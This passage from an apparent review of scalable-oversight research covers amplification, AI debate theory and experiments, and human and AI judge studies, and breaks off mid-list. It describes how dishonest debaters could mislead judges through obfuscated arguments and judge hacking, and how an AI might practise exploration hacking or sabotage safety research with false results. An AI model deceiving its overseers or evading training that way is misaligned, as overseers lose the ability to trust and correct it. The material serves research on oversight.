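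The distillation step could also introduce bad behaviour. Yudkowsky accepts that a perfect imitation of a good person would be as trustworthy as that person, but he thinks perfect imitation is harder than doing a task well. People are much cleverer than pocket calculators, for instance, but can't imitate one without pencil and paper. Developers would have to settle for imperfect imitation, and its safety would depend on the imperfections. A slightly less intelligent copy of Christiano would probably be fine, but a copy that merely seems human to other people could have any fault that people can't detect.

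Yudkowsky gives the example of a program that solves a Rubik's Cube but also makes the computer's memory emit mobile phone signals. Annotators can easily check that the program solves the cube, but checking that it does nothing else is much harder. He calls this the "X-and-only-X" problem.

Christiano also considers perfect imitation implausible and doesn't rely on it. He wants the overseer to be a person assisted by the current model, so that the overseer is always somewhat more capable than the model in training. The overseer would also need to see enough of that model's internal workings to recognise what an action is for, and developers would need ways to find the rare situations in which the model behaves badly. He calls both problems hard and says he would largely lose hope if either proved impossible.

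The 2018 experiments can't settle this disagreement, because the program that stood in for the person had no values that could be lost in training, and every question had a single correct answer.

### Whether short conversations can add up to expertise

Yudkowsky also doubts that people who each work for only a short time can reach every kind of competence. He imagines people who know only arithmetic, can learn algebra in a day, and are then replaced. He asks how they could invent Hessian-free optimisation, a technique for training neural networks that relies on calculus and has no simple everyday explanation. They might do it by mechanically following the steps of a more intelligent program, but they wouldn't understand that program, so their good intentions wouldn't affect what it did.

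Christiano thinks this disagreement is about which tasks can be split up, and that experiments could resolve it. He concedes that if the people end up running a program with bad aims of its own, the original problem returns.

In the comments, he defends the idea that 100,000 scientists working for one week each, one after another, could match one scientist working for a year. Different people could pursue different approaches, test different hypotheses or examine different observations. They could even divide up a single idea, with each person understanding a different condition that a theory must meet.

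A commenter finds this plausible for people who have a week, but not for people who have ten minutes. If it takes two days to learn what others have discovered, somebody with a week has five days left to add to it. Somebody with ten minutes can't catch up, so the knowledge would exist only in the messages between people, and no one could check it. Ought's relay experiment seems to support this objection, since one player spent all ten minutes reading other people's notes.

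Yudkowsky also argues that amplification lacks an outside check on whether its answers have improved, unlike AlphaGo, the Go-playing program that Christiano uses as a model for it. AlphaGo searches through many possible moves, learns to predict the result of the search, and then searches again with better predictions. Its progress can always be checked because the rules of Go determine who wins. Amplification can only build on the person's own sense of what a good answer is. Christiano agrees that amplification can't do better than letting the person think for as long as they like, but he expects that people who did this would eventually reach good enough answers.

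Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher whose summary of the exchange appears in the comments, suspected that many important tasks can't easily be split up, but was optimistic that experiments would show whether this is true.

### Assistants with the policy's blind spots

Developers will often use the same model, or a close relative, to produce the answers and to criticise them. A model that has learned something false may state it in an answer and then fail to object to it in the critique.

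Suppose 10% of a model's answers are wrong: 6% contain a slip that the model can recognise on a second look, and 4% repeat something false that it learned in training. At best, a critic based on the same model will catch every slip but miss the false claims. Annotators who trust that critic will approve 94% of the answers, including every answer with a false claim. Training on their labels can remove the slips, but will reward the false claims as if they were true.

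The critic still helps, because recognising a mistake is often easier than avoiding it. Saunders and colleagues had one model write summaries and critique them, and the critiques helped annotators find flaws. But they also found signs that a model can often detect a bad answer without being able to describe what is wrong with it, and this gap did not clearly shrink in larger models. Annotators may therefore never be told about some flaws that the model can detect.

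Annotators can sometimes expose a gap in the model's knowledge by asking the same question in several ways, as Bowman and colleagues' participants did. This works when the model's answers vary, but not when the model has learned something false and repeats it consistently.

Developers can also train the critic on information that the policy doesn't have. CriticGPT learned from contractors who knew where the bugs were because they had inserted them, so it could learn to find mistakes that the model writing the code would have missed. But people can only insert bugs they can think of, and McAleese and colleagues note that these are quite different from the mistakes models make naturally. If a future model makes a kind of mistake that no contractor has imagined, neither the critic nor the annotator will have practised finding it.

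## How debate is meant to let a weaker judge pick the right answer

A critic can also learn from an opponent instead of from planted bugs. In debate, two AI systems train against each other, and each can win by exposing the other's mistakes. If one discovers a new way to mislead the judge, the other gains by learning to point it out.

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, gave the game these rules:

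1. Both debaters receive a question.
2. Each debater gives an answer. The two answers may be the same.
3. The debaters take turns making short statements, up to a fixed number.
4. A judge, who may be far less capable than the debaters, reads the debate and picks the winner.
5. The verdict becomes the reward for training. The game is zero-sum, so whatever one debater gains, the other loses.

Developers might tell the judge to pick the debater who said the most useful true thing. They can fit a reward model to a sample of the judge's verdicts, as in RLHF. Both debaters can be copies of one model, which keeps them evenly matched. After training, developers can use that model's answers without running debates.

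These debaters choose their own answers and may even agree, unlike lawyers, who have to argue for their client. Irving and colleagues hope that the winning strategy for both debaters is then to tell the truth as convincingly as possible. This depends on their central claim that lying in a debate is harder than refuting a lie. They say that only experiments can show whether it holds in a particular setting.

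### From 200 pages to one sentence

Suppose a judge has only a few minutes to decide whether a 200-page loan agreement lets the bank raise the interest rate before 2030. The correct answer is yes. Alice, the first debater, says no, and Bob says yes.

| Move | What the debater claims | What the judge would have to read to settle it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Alice: the rate is fixed until 2030 | 200 pages |
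| 2 | Bob: part 4 lets the bank raise it | 20 pages |
| 3 | Alice: part 4 allows increases only for borrowers who pay late | The same 20 pages |
| 4 | Bob: clause 4.7 allows them for every borrower | Half a page |
| 5 | Alice: clause 4.7 only lets the bank lower the rate | One sentence |
| 6 | Bob quotes the sentence, which lets the bank "raise or lower" the rate | Nothing more |

Alice could have told a different lie, for example that another clause overrides 4.7. Bob would then have challenged her to name it, and the judge could have read that clause instead. The judge sees only one path through the possible arguments, but that path is informative if both debaters chose their best moves. Similarly, a beginner can tell which of two Go players is stronger by seeing who wins, without understanding the moves.

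For this to work, a debater who abandons one line of argument for another has to lose. Otherwise, Alice could keep changing the subject until the debate ended. The quotation also has to be genuine, so the software should copy it from the agreement.

### How far a perfect judge could go

A judge who can check only small claims could settle much larger questions if two perfect debaters kept narrowing the dispute. Irving and colleagues illustrate this with prime numbers. Suppose Alice claims there are 26 primes below 100, when there are 25. She has to split the range in two and give a count for each half. The counts must add up to 26, so at least one is wrong, and Bob picks a half with a wrong count. They repeat this until one number is left, which the judge can check.

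| Range in dispute | Alice's count | True count |
|---|---|---|
| 1–99 | 26 | 25 |
| 50–99 | 11 | 10 |
| 75–99 | 5 | 4 |
| 87–99 | 3 | 2 |
| 93–99 | 2 | 1 |
| 93–95 | 1 | 0 |
| 93 | 1 | 0 |

The judge only has to check the additions and notice that 93 is 3 × 31. About 30 splits would be enough for the primes up to a billion. If Alice had given the true count, Bob would have had no false half to pick.

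To state the general result exactly, the researchers replace the judge with a computer program, H, that runs in polynomial time. This means the number of steps H takes grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. In the table below, q is the question, ∃x means "there is a statement x" and ∀y means "for every statement y".

| Who helps the judge | When the answer is yes | Questions the judge can settle |
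|---|---|---|
| Nobody | H(q) = 1 | P |
| One adviser | ∃x H(q, x) = 1 | NP |
| Two debaters with one statement each | ∃x ∀y H(q, x, y) = 1 | Σ₂P |
| Two debaters with polynomially many statements | ∃x₀ ∀x₁ ∃x₂ … H(q, x₀, x₁, x₂, …) = 1 | PSPACE |

In this analogy, P contains the questions that the judge can answer alone, and NP contains those where an adviser can supply a solution that the judge can check, such as a completed sudoku. The robot's backflip belongs to NP because people could recognise it but not demonstrate it.

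PSPACE contains every question that a computer can answer with a polynomial amount of memory, even if this takes exponentially many steps. The theorem is that for any yes-or-no problem in PSPACE, there is a polynomial-time judge H and a polynomial number of statements such that the last formula in the table gives the right answer. Alice argues for yes. If yes is correct, she can choose each statement in response to Bob's so that she wins whatever he says. If no is correct, Bob can do the same. Computer scientists believe that PSPACE is much larger than NP, though nobody has proved it.

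### What the analogy assumes

The theory models human judgment as H, which never makes a mistake, but real people tend to accept bad arguments for things they already believe. If one debater, Alice, opens with a popular falsehood, her opponent Bob may be unable to change the judge's mind. The judge must also rule against a debater once any of her points is refuted. A person might hear Bob refute Alice's weaker argument and still side with her because her other argument was moving.

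The judge may not understand the subject either. Irving and colleagues imagine a dispute over a proof thousands of pages long, which comes down to whether one line about "functors" follows from three others that both debaters accept. A judge who has never heard of functors might still be able to check the logic. The researchers expect readers to be uneasy about this, since one debater might slip in a line that only looks logical. Evidence spread over many weak pieces can also be a problem, as in Ought's test, because a debate examines only one of them.

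The result also makes several assumptions about the debaters:

- Each finds the best possible move, however much computation it takes.
- They are equally strong, since a much stronger Alice could tell lies that Bob can't refute.
- Training reaches the best strategies and stays there. Two honest debaters might forget how to expose lies because they never meet any, and then one of them could start winning by lying.
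- Nearly perfect play is nearly as honest as perfect play.

### Recognising a digit from a few pixels

Irving and colleagues tested a small version of the game on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. The debaters saw the whole image, while the judge, a small neural network, saw only four or six of its pixels. An honest debater named the true digit and a liar named a false one. They took turns revealing pixels, which they could choose but not alter. The debaters were search programs that tried 10,000 continuations before each move.

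| Pixels shown | Judge's accuracy with random pixels | Honest wins, liar free to change its claim | Honest wins, liar bound to its claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 48.2% | 59.7% | 85.2% |
| 6 | 59.4% | 74.4% | 88.9% |

In the last column, the honest debater counted as winning only if it could beat all nine possible lies about an image. Making the liar commit to one digit helped the honest debater a lot, because the liar could no longer change its answer to fit the pixels already revealed. The most successful lies were calling a 5 an 8 and calling a 4 a 9. The researchers think this is because the debaters could reveal only pixels with ink in them, so an honest debater couldn't show that part of an 8 was missing.

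The experiment shows that honesty can have an advantage, but it compares debate with randomly chosen pixels. A fairer comparison is consultancy, in which a single AI argues for one answer and nobody opposes it. *Quantilized debate and consultancy in image environments* compared the two on six sets of images, showing the judge 4 of 36 squares. When the judge had learned only from random squares, a powerful consultant could exploit its mistakes, and debate picked the right answer 4.8% to 22.9% more often. But debate was never more than 2.9% better than a consultant with no skill at choosing squares. Using such a consultant is much like averaging the judge's opinion over many random selections.

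Debate did about as well as consultancy when the judge trained on the same kind of evidence it would later assess. So the opponent in these experiments seems mainly to have limited how far the first AI could exploit the judge. The experiments show little sign of the extra power expected from the complexity result, but a few squares of an image may give the debaters too little to argue about.

### Arguments with a flaw that nobody can find

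OpenAI researchers also looked for either debate rules under which the honest debater wins or a dishonest strategy that reliably beats an honest one. In the debates between people that *Writeup* describes, one expert defended the right answer and another defended a clearly worse one. In 2020, Barnes and Christiano described such a dishonest strategy, which they called an obfuscated argument. The dishonest debater gives a long argument containing a mistake that neither debater can find.

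Suppose Alice claims that a 600-digit number is prime. She argues that it has no factor in the lower half of the possible range and none in the upper half. Bob runs a quick test that shows the number isn't prime, so he knows one of her two statements is false. But nobody knows a quick way to find the factors of such a number, so he can only guess which half to challenge. Alice then splits that half, and he has to guess again. He would need to guess right about 1,000 times in a row to reach a factor.

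Here Bob can justify his doubt by showing the judge the quick test. In other cases he may have no such test, and his reason for doubting Alice may be a pattern he learned from millions of examples and can't put into words.

No simple rule for the judge solves this. Suppose an argument has 100 steps, and Bob is sure that one is wrong but doesn't know which. If he has to name the step, he will be right 1% of the time, and the false argument will usually win. If he only has to say there is a mistake somewhere, he can defeat every long argument, including the sound ones. The complexity result avoids the problem by giving Bob unlimited computing power, so he can always find the factor.

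### When a person could have checked every step

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, removed the honest debater's need for unlimited computing power in one class of problems. The honest debater does little more work than solving the problem would take, and still beats a dishonest debater with unlimited computing power. The judge does even less work, which is why they call the method doubly efficient.

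They treat human judgement as an oracle, a black box that answers whenever someone consults it. Their example is an AI that drafts a long legal contract, in which a misplaced comma could cost millions. Suppose a thorough review would take a million small steps, some of which need a person's judgement. Alice carries out the review and records its state at the halfway point. If Bob's own review had reached a different state by then, Alice's first mistake is in the first half. Otherwise, it is in the second. After 20 halvings, one step is left for a person to judge.

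The number of human judgements stays the same however long the contract is. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also extend the result to judgements that vary at random. The 2018 method struggled with randomness because Alice could report that 100 coin tosses all came up heads. Each toss would be plausible on its own, but the whole series would be almost impossible.

Bob can always find Alice's mistake here because he can carry out the review himself. The debaters must therefore be able to write out reasoning that a careful person with enough time could check from beginning to end. Brown-Cohen and colleagues call this requirement a key limitation. It rules out the 600-digit number, where Bob can't search every range, and any conclusion an AI reaches by a hunch. According to *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, natural attempts to extend the method with recursive debates, which keep splitting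 a problem into smaller ones, bring back the obfuscated arguments.

### Estimating instead of accusing

The same three researchers changed Bob's task in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025). Alice, the prover, splits her claim into smaller ones. Bob, the estimator, gives a probability that each is true instead of having to name the false one. Alice then picks one of the smaller claims and says whether Bob's estimate is too high or too low, and the debate continues about that claim.

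Suppose Alice's argument has 100 steps, one of them is wrong, and neither debater knows which. Bob gives each step a 99% probability of being correct. If Alice says that his estimate for step 40 is too low, the step will turn out to be correct 99 times in 100, as he predicted. She therefore can't show that his estimates are wrong. Together, those estimates imply a large chance of a mistake somewhere, so her conclusion remains unproven.

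But a dishonest Bob could do the same to a sound argument by doubting each step slightly. If an argument needs all 100 steps and their errors are independent, lowering the estimated probability that each step is correct from 99.9% to 99% reduces the chance that the conclusion holds from 90% to 37%. The protocol therefore requires Alice's argument to be stable, meaning that small changes in the estimates must not change the conclusion much. An argument that needs only 80 of its 100 pieces of evidence to be right is much more stable. If the probability of each piece falls from 90% to 88%, the conclusion is still more than 99% likely.

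For a change to a computer program, Alice would have to supply enough tests to make it likely that the code works, even if Bob doubts that any single test proves much. If she is honest and has a stable way of splitting the problem into parts that the debaters can solve, she can always win. An honest Bob can win on average against a dishonest Alice using about as much computation as she does, even if her argument is obfuscated.

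However, Alice may lose when she is right but has no stable argument. This could easily happen with a long mathematical proof, where one wrong step invalidates the whole proof, unless she can split it into parts that leave Bob little room for doubt. Nobody knows how many important questions have stable arguments.

### How much the judge has to read

In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) worked out how little a judge needs to read. They define a problem's debate query complexity as the smallest number of bits (zeros and ones) in the question and the debate that a judge must inspect to be sure of the right verdict. The debate can be any length.

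Suppose a calculation consists of about a million logic gates, each of which combines two bits into one. Alice writes down the output of every gate. Bob either accepts her work or gives the 20-bit number of one gate whose output doesn't follow from its inputs. The judge reads that number, then Alice's values for the gate's output and two inputs, which makes 23 bits in total. In general, the judge reads at most log₂(s) + 3 bits for a circuit with s gates, so doubling the size of the calculation adds only one bit.

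The judge can't do much better than this. A judge who reads k bits, choosing each one based on the ones before, has at most 2ᵏ positions they might look at. If the answer depends on every bit of a million-bit question, the judge must therefore read at least 20 bits. The paper's main theorem is that a judge who reads a number of bits proportional to log n, where n is the length of the question, can settle exactly the problems in PSPACE/poly. This class is PSPACE with some fixed extra information for each question length. It is also everything that debate can efficiently decide, so a judge who reads this little can settle everything that one who reads the whole debate could. Letting the judge choose bits at random doesn't help in this case.

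These figures are for an ideal case in which the debaters again have unlimited computing power, so Bob always finds the faulty gate and obfuscated arguments can't arise. A person also needs more than a few bits to understand a clause in a contract. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) uses a measure closer to human effort. It treats each human judgement as one call to an oracle and looks for protocols that need few calls.

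### A judge who gets some sentences wrong

All these methods lead the judge to a single point, which makes the judge's errors more dangerous than in ordinary labelling. Suppose a debate could end at any of 1,000 sentences and the judge is wrong about ten of them. If the sentence were chosen at random, the judge would be wrong only 1% of the time. A debater who knows the judge's weaknesses may be able to steer the debate to one of those ten every time.

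Voudouris, Witte and Akata describe a problem they call judge hacking in *Judge hacking in recursive debate protocols* (2026). According to the summary by Carro, Mester and colleagues in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), they argue that systematic errors by the judge could let dishonest debaters win, and that a diverse jury might reduce the risk. Irving and colleagues had suggested in 2018 that a majority vote of several judges might be better than one judge.

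As with annotators who vote on the steps of an argument, a jury helps only if its members make different mistakes. If they are all wrong about the same five sentences, the jury will misjudge those sentences every time. Five errors in 1,000 sentences would be a small error rate in ordinary labelling, but a dishonest debater can win if it can steer the debate to just one of those five.

Voudouris and his co-authors leave open how to design such juries, including how diverse they should be, whether members should discuss the case, and whether to mix people with AI judges. Carro and colleagues have begun to test these choices, but their debaters argued for fixed statements and didn't search for the claims most likely to fool a jury.

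Irving (2025), in *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, assumes that the judge is wrong on at most a small share of questions, ε, but that nobody knows which ones. One debater, Alice, tries to establish a claim, and the other, Bob, tries to refute it and may change some of the judge's answers. If Alice can win even when Bob chooses the errors that hurt her most, her case doesn't depend on the judge being right about any particular small set of questions.

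### Debating what matters

Debate can still help with evaluative questions, because people often decide them without knowing the relevant facts. Suppose Alice recommends the treatment with the better survival odds, and Bob replies that the pain it causes usually lasts for years. The judge can check this in a medical report and may change their mind. But once the debaters agree on every fact, the verdict depends on the judge's own values.

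A judge who has heard the best arguments on both sides is probably a better guide than an annotator with four seconds. But the theorems don't show that this judge's values are right, because they define the correct answer as whatever the oracle gives. The limit on errors in Irving's proposal has a similar problem. In a comment on the proposal, Wei Dai asks how anyone could measure ε by experiment when many of the questions have no source of ground truth.

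The debaters can also argue that the question has no clear answer. In Irving and colleagues' example of choosing between Bali and Alaska for a holiday, Alice might say that the two are too different to compare. Bob could defeat this only by naming an advantage of Bali that nothing about Alaska offsets. Irving and colleagues want judges to reward a debater who justifies such uncertainty, but debate would be useless if this argument always won. They also admit that someone could trust debate to tell cats from dogs and still doubt that it would talk people out of mistaken moral views.

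### An argument that a debate-trained AI is safe

*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) sets out what else would have to be true before a company could rely on debate. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. This one concerns an AI that does safety research inside an AI company and might sabotage it, for example by reporting false results. It has four steps:

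| Step | Support so far | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| The AI has become good at debate | Developers can measure how often it wins | A guarantee that it tried the best strategies in training and didn't avoid some of them |
| An AI that is good at debate is mostly honest | Theorems that hold under strict assumptions | Evidence that real arguments are stable and that judges' errors are rare enough |
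| It stays honest while in use | A plan to continue training it on its new work | Evidence that this would correct dishonesty in time |
| The setting can tolerate a few mistakes | The AI works only inside the company and isn't extremely superhuman | Security good enough to prevent a single disastrous action |

The first gap is exploration hacking, in which an AI avoids trying certain behaviours during training so that training can't reinforce them. If the AI never tried an honest argument that would have won, its results wouldn't show that honesty loses.

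The second step depends most directly on the theory of debate, and the evidence for that step is weakest where people can't supply the right answer. The third and fourth steps depend on each other, because continued training can correct an AI only after it has made mistakes. Buhl and colleagues think it is reasonable to assume that a few mistakes would be tolerable in this setting if the company's security is good enough. A system whose first serious mistake could be disastrous would need a different argument.

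*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) criticises alignment safety cases more generally, arguing that safety cases for AI have mostly served to justify systems that developers have already built. In industries where failures can kill people, engineers instead use safety cases to look for hazards throughout a system's life.

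## How well people judge AI debates

The theorems about debate assume a judge who rarely makes mistakes. Researchers measure how often real judges go wrong by using questions with known answers. One debater argues for the correct answer, another argues for a wrong one, and the researchers count how often the judge picks correctly. An accuracy of 80% is evidence that debate helps only if the same judges would have done worse without it.

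### What to compare debate with

The simplest way to evaluate debate is to compare it with judges answering alone. Most studies also compare it with consultancy, which *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) introduced. In consultancy, a single consultant argues unopposed for one of two answers, and the judge can question them. The researchers assign the consultant's answer at random, so it is wrong half the time.

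Consultancy was meant as a worst case of RLHF, because a consultant told to defend a falsehood does on purpose what a model may learn to do from mistaken labels. According to *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026), anyone deciding whether to accept a chatbot's answer is in the same position as the judge in a consultancy.

A useful chatbot is right much more than half the time, which can reverse debate's advantage over a single AI consultant. Suppose a judge always believes the consultant. If the consultant is randomly assigned one of two answers to defend, the judge will be right 50% of the time. If the consultant instead chooses its own answer, and that answer is correct on 90% of questions, the judge will be right 90% of the time. A debate that produces 80% accuracy is 30 points better than the first setup and 10 points worse than the second.

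Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, concede that randomly assigning the consultant's answer probably makes consultancy easy to beat. They also tested open consultancy, in which the consultant chooses its answer. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) describes double consultancy, in which the judge reads one consultant's case for each answer. Neither consultant replies to the other, so any advantage debate has over double consultancy should come from the rebuttals. Double consultancy was the strongest baseline in that work, according to *Confirmation bias* (2025).

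### Stories that the judge can't read

Kenton and colleagues describe the earliest experiments with people, two 2022 studies by Alicia Parrish and others in which people argued for one or two turns about passages from the reading dataset QuALITY. Neither study found a significant improvement in the judges' accuracy.

Michael and colleagues had more success with longer debates and skilled debaters. They recruited 19 people, 12 of them from New York University's debate team, who took turns as debaters and judges. The questions were about science-fiction stories of around 6,300 tokens. Only the debaters could read the story, but they could quote short extracts to the judge, which the software marked as genuine. The judge decided when to end the debate.

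In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) used similar stories but had AI models do all the debating. They trained 30 human judges and kept 21 of them, choosing those who agreed with the others and explained their verdicts well.

| Study | Debaters | Judges | Judge alone | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues | People | People | About 50% | 74% | 84% |
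| Michael and colleagues | GPT-4 | People | About 50% | 80% | 78% |
| Khan and colleagues | GPT-4-Turbo | People | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| Khan and colleagues | GPT-4-Turbo | AI models | 48% | 54% | 76% |

Human judges were about 10 percentage points more accurate with debate than with consultancy in two of the three comparisons. Their accuracy with debate came close to that of people who could read the whole story, which Michael and colleagues put at about 92.5%. Debaters in that study revealed only 3.5% of the text on average.

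The exception, with GPT-4 as the debater, seems to arise because GPT-4 was unconvincing when it defended wrong answers. Judges were right 87% of the time when GPT-4 was a consultant for the wrong answer, compared with 74% when it argued for the right one. Human consultants were more convincing and deceived the judge in 40% of the sessions where they defended a wrong answer. The difference between human debate and human consultancy is still somewhat uncertain, because it was only just significant (p = 0.04) and the researchers added consultancy about four months after the debates began, so the two groups contained different people.

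The result also depends on the random assignment, which made about half the consultants dishonest. The judges were right 74% of the time overall and 60% of the time with dishonest consultants, so they must have been right about 88% of the time with honest ones. If 86% of the consultants had been honest and the judges had behaved the same way, consultancy would have matched debate. In practice, judges who knew that most consultants were honest would probably trust them more, and so accept more of the remaining lies.

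The mistakes in the two formats had different causes. In 52% of the wrong verdicts after consultancy, the judge had failed to get the key evidence out of a dishonest consultant. After debates, the most common problem was that the honest debater left out important evidence from the story (46%). The researchers could list several causes for the same mistake. In 25% of the wrong verdicts, the judge had stopped after a single round, before either debater could answer the other. Making judges wait one more round would probably prevent some of these mistakes.

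### When nothing is hidden

Debate can easily help judges when the story is hidden from them, because on their own they can do little better than guess, and almost any information is useful. A genuine quotation is good evidence whichever debater supplies it. If one debater claims that the captain died on the Moon, and the other quotes a line from the next day in which he eats breakfast, the judge can see who is right without any expertise.

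An annotator judging a long proof can see every line but can't tell whether the lines are correct. Kenton and colleagues therefore compared tasks with a text hidden from the judge to tasks where the judge saw everything, such as maths problems, logic puzzles and graduate-level science questions. The debaters and judges were AI models, and the judges were usually weaker than the debaters.

When debaters could read a text that was hidden from the judges, judges did better with a debate than on their own, but no better than judges who could read the text. When nothing was hidden, debate had at best a small advantage over answering alone, and sometimes none. Debate beat consultancy, in which a single AI argues for one answer, on all nine tasks. But consultancy was easy to beat because the consultant's answer was assigned at random and so was often wrong.

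The results with freely chosen answers are more useful. In open consultancy, judges were as easily convinced when the consultant had chosen a wrong answer as when it had chosen the right one. When a second debater argued against the chosen answer, judges were slightly worse at accepting right answers and much better at rejecting wrong ones. Debate therefore makes a judge less likely to approve an AI's sincere mistake, but if the AI is rarely wrong, the additional rejections of correct answers may outweigh that benefit.

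Kenton and colleagues suspect that the models were unused to judging debates, since developers mostly train them to answer questions directly. This is plausible, but the experiment can't distinguish this explanation from the possibility that debate adds little when the judge already has all the information.

### Judges who already have an opinion

The science-fiction stories were also convenient because nobody had an opinion about them beforehand. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) chose a subject on which people do have opinions, COVID-19. They recruited 34 people with mainstream views about the disease and 34 sceptics, who judged whether specific claims about it were true. GPT-4o argued one side in the consultancies and both sides in the debates, with scientific sources to cite. They ran 448 sessions of each kind.

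Debate raised accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%, while consultancy lowered it slightly, from 61.4% to 60.0%. Among people with mainstream views, debate improved accuracy by 6.9 points, about the same as for sceptics. The paper's headline figure for the mainstream group, a 15.2-point advantage for debate over consultancy, also reflects consultancy making these judges less accurate and small differences in the groups' starting accuracy. Among sceptics, debate's advantage was 4.7 points, which was not statistically significant.

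The consultancy average also hides two large and opposite effects, which the paper's counts make it possible to separate:

| What the judge heard | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|
| A consultant arguing for the right answer | 62% | 84% |
| A consultant arguing for the wrong answer | 61% | 37% |
| A debate | 63% | 70% |

An honest consultant was much more helpful than a debate, and a dishonest consultant was very harmful. On these figures, a consultant who was honest 70% of the time would have done as well as debate. This threshold is lower than the 86% in the story experiment because debate was less helpful here.

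### Twenty-three changes of mind

Carro and colleagues ran the largest recent study, with 507 people in five experiments. The topics were scientific developments that most people know little about, such as nuclear fusion and supersonic aircraft. In one debate, the true statement was that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, and the false one was that it only funded research into them and gave up because they weren't viable. The honest debater pointed out that Concorde was already carrying passengers in 1976. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote all the arguments, and each participant saw only one debate or consultancy.

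Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% among the 92 people who read a debate about their question (p = .028). Among the 80 who talked to a consultant, it fell from 51.3% to 48.8%. The debate group started 10 points lower and so had more room to improve, which means that comparing the two changes exaggerates the benefit of debate. The final accuracies differ by about 9 points, which could easily be due to chance in groups this small.

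The number of people who changed their minds is more informative. In the debate group, 19 people switched from wrong to right and 4 from right to wrong. In the consultancy group, 16 switched from wrong to right and 18 from right to wrong. If the debate group had changed their minds at the same rates as the consultancy group, their final accuracy would have been about 47% instead of 57.6%.

These rates look much like those of the mainstream judges in the COVID-19 study:

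| Study and format | Wrong judges who became right | Right judges who became wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Rahman and colleagues, debate | 43% | 13% |
| Rahman and colleagues, consultancy | 42% | 36% |
| Carro and colleagues, debate | 35% | 11% |
| Carro and colleagues, consultancy | 41% | 44% |

In both studies, debate corrected few if any more mistaken judges than consultancy did, but it misled far fewer of those who were already right. When one debater argues against a correct answer, the opponent gives judges a reason to keep it. However, many of the judges misled in the consultancy groups had a consultant who was instructed to mislead them, so debate's advantage would be smaller if consultants were more honest.

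Consultancy also made people more confident without making them more accurate. In Carro and colleagues' study, average confidence rose from 57 to 73 out of 100 with a consultant, and from 58 to 68 with a debate. After debates, confidence helped somewhat to identify reliable judgements. Keeping only those with a confidence of at least 85 raised accuracy from 61.3% to 75.0%, but discarded nearly three-quarters of the judgements.

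### Related questions and voting

Carro and colleagues also tested whether a debate helped people answer a different question on the same topic. For example, someone who read the debate about the 1970s ban might later be asked whether an accident in 2000 involved a commercial supersonic flight or a test flight. Accuracy was 50.6% on the first question before the debate and 58.4% on the related question afterwards.

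The benefit may transfer, but this experiment doesn't establish it. The researchers conclude that it seems to transfer because 58.4% is almost the same as the 57.6% in the ordinary debate group. But after they corrected for the number of tests they ran, the result was not distinguishable from guessing (p = 1.0). The difference between the two groups could also be anywhere from 15 points in one direction to 13 in the other, so their similarity is weak evidence.

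The study's best results came from combining the answers of three people who had read the same debate. When the answers of more confident people counted for more, accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it (p = .028). With an ordinary majority vote, it rose from 43.1% to 62.5%.

The researchers formed these 72 groups after the experiments, using people from three of them, so the members never voted together. In those experiments, individuals were right about 59% of the time after a debate. Three independent judges with that accuracy would produce a correct majority about 63% of the time, so the ordinary vote did about as well as expected. Weighting votes by confidence got only two more of the 72 groups right, which is far too few to show that it helps.

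In another experiment, small groups of people read a debate and then discussed the question for up to ten minutes. Afterwards they were more confident but no more accurate (62.2%, compared with 63.0% before). Voting is also cheaper than discussion and keeps the judges' mistakes more independent, which any jury depends on.

### AI models as judges

People are expensive, so developers would like AI models to judge debates too. Carro and colleagues gave the same debates to eight models, and the results for six of them were as follows:

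| Judge | Before the debate | After the debate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 79.0% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

Only the gain for GPT-5.2 and the loss for Gemma-3-4B, the smallest of these models, were statistically significant. The larger models could already answer most of the questions correctly without a debate, so they had little room to improve. Gemma-3-4B could also answer many correctly on its own, but it switched to wrong answers after the debate.

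To test whether debate corrects mistakes, the researchers instructed models to start from either a true or a false belief about the topic. Debate improved Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy from 50.3% to 60.1%. Claude Sonnet 4 held more firmly to whichever belief it started with, so its accuracy fell from 13.1% to 8.1% when that belief was false. Claude may just have been following the prompt, which included instructions to answer from the given point of view, although it also included instructions to change its mind if the debate gave strong reasons.

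Panels of seven models did no better than panels of three. When three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 discussed the question and had to agree on an answer, their accuracy fell from 49.0% to 44.0%.

These results seem to conflict with Khan and colleagues' finding that debate raised the accuracy of AI judges to 76%. Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps a judge who lacks information more than one who has to give up a belief. Khan and colleagues' judges couldn't have known what happened in the stories, whereas the newer models either already knew the facts or were told to believe something false. Rahman and colleagues had better results with models that imitated people of particular backgrounds and beliefs, which reached 78.5% accuracy after a debate, compared with 70.1% for people and 69.8% for models without such a persona.

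### Longer speeches and more jargon

In all of these experiments, the debaters were trying to win, but the researchers didn't make them exploit particular weaknesses in the judge. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, did this on purpose. They took four detective stories with known solutions and wrote a debate about each, in which one side accused the real culprit and the other accused an innocent suspect. They then rewrote one side's speeches with one of four techniques:

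- Anchoring makes use of people's tendency to stick to the first thing they heard.
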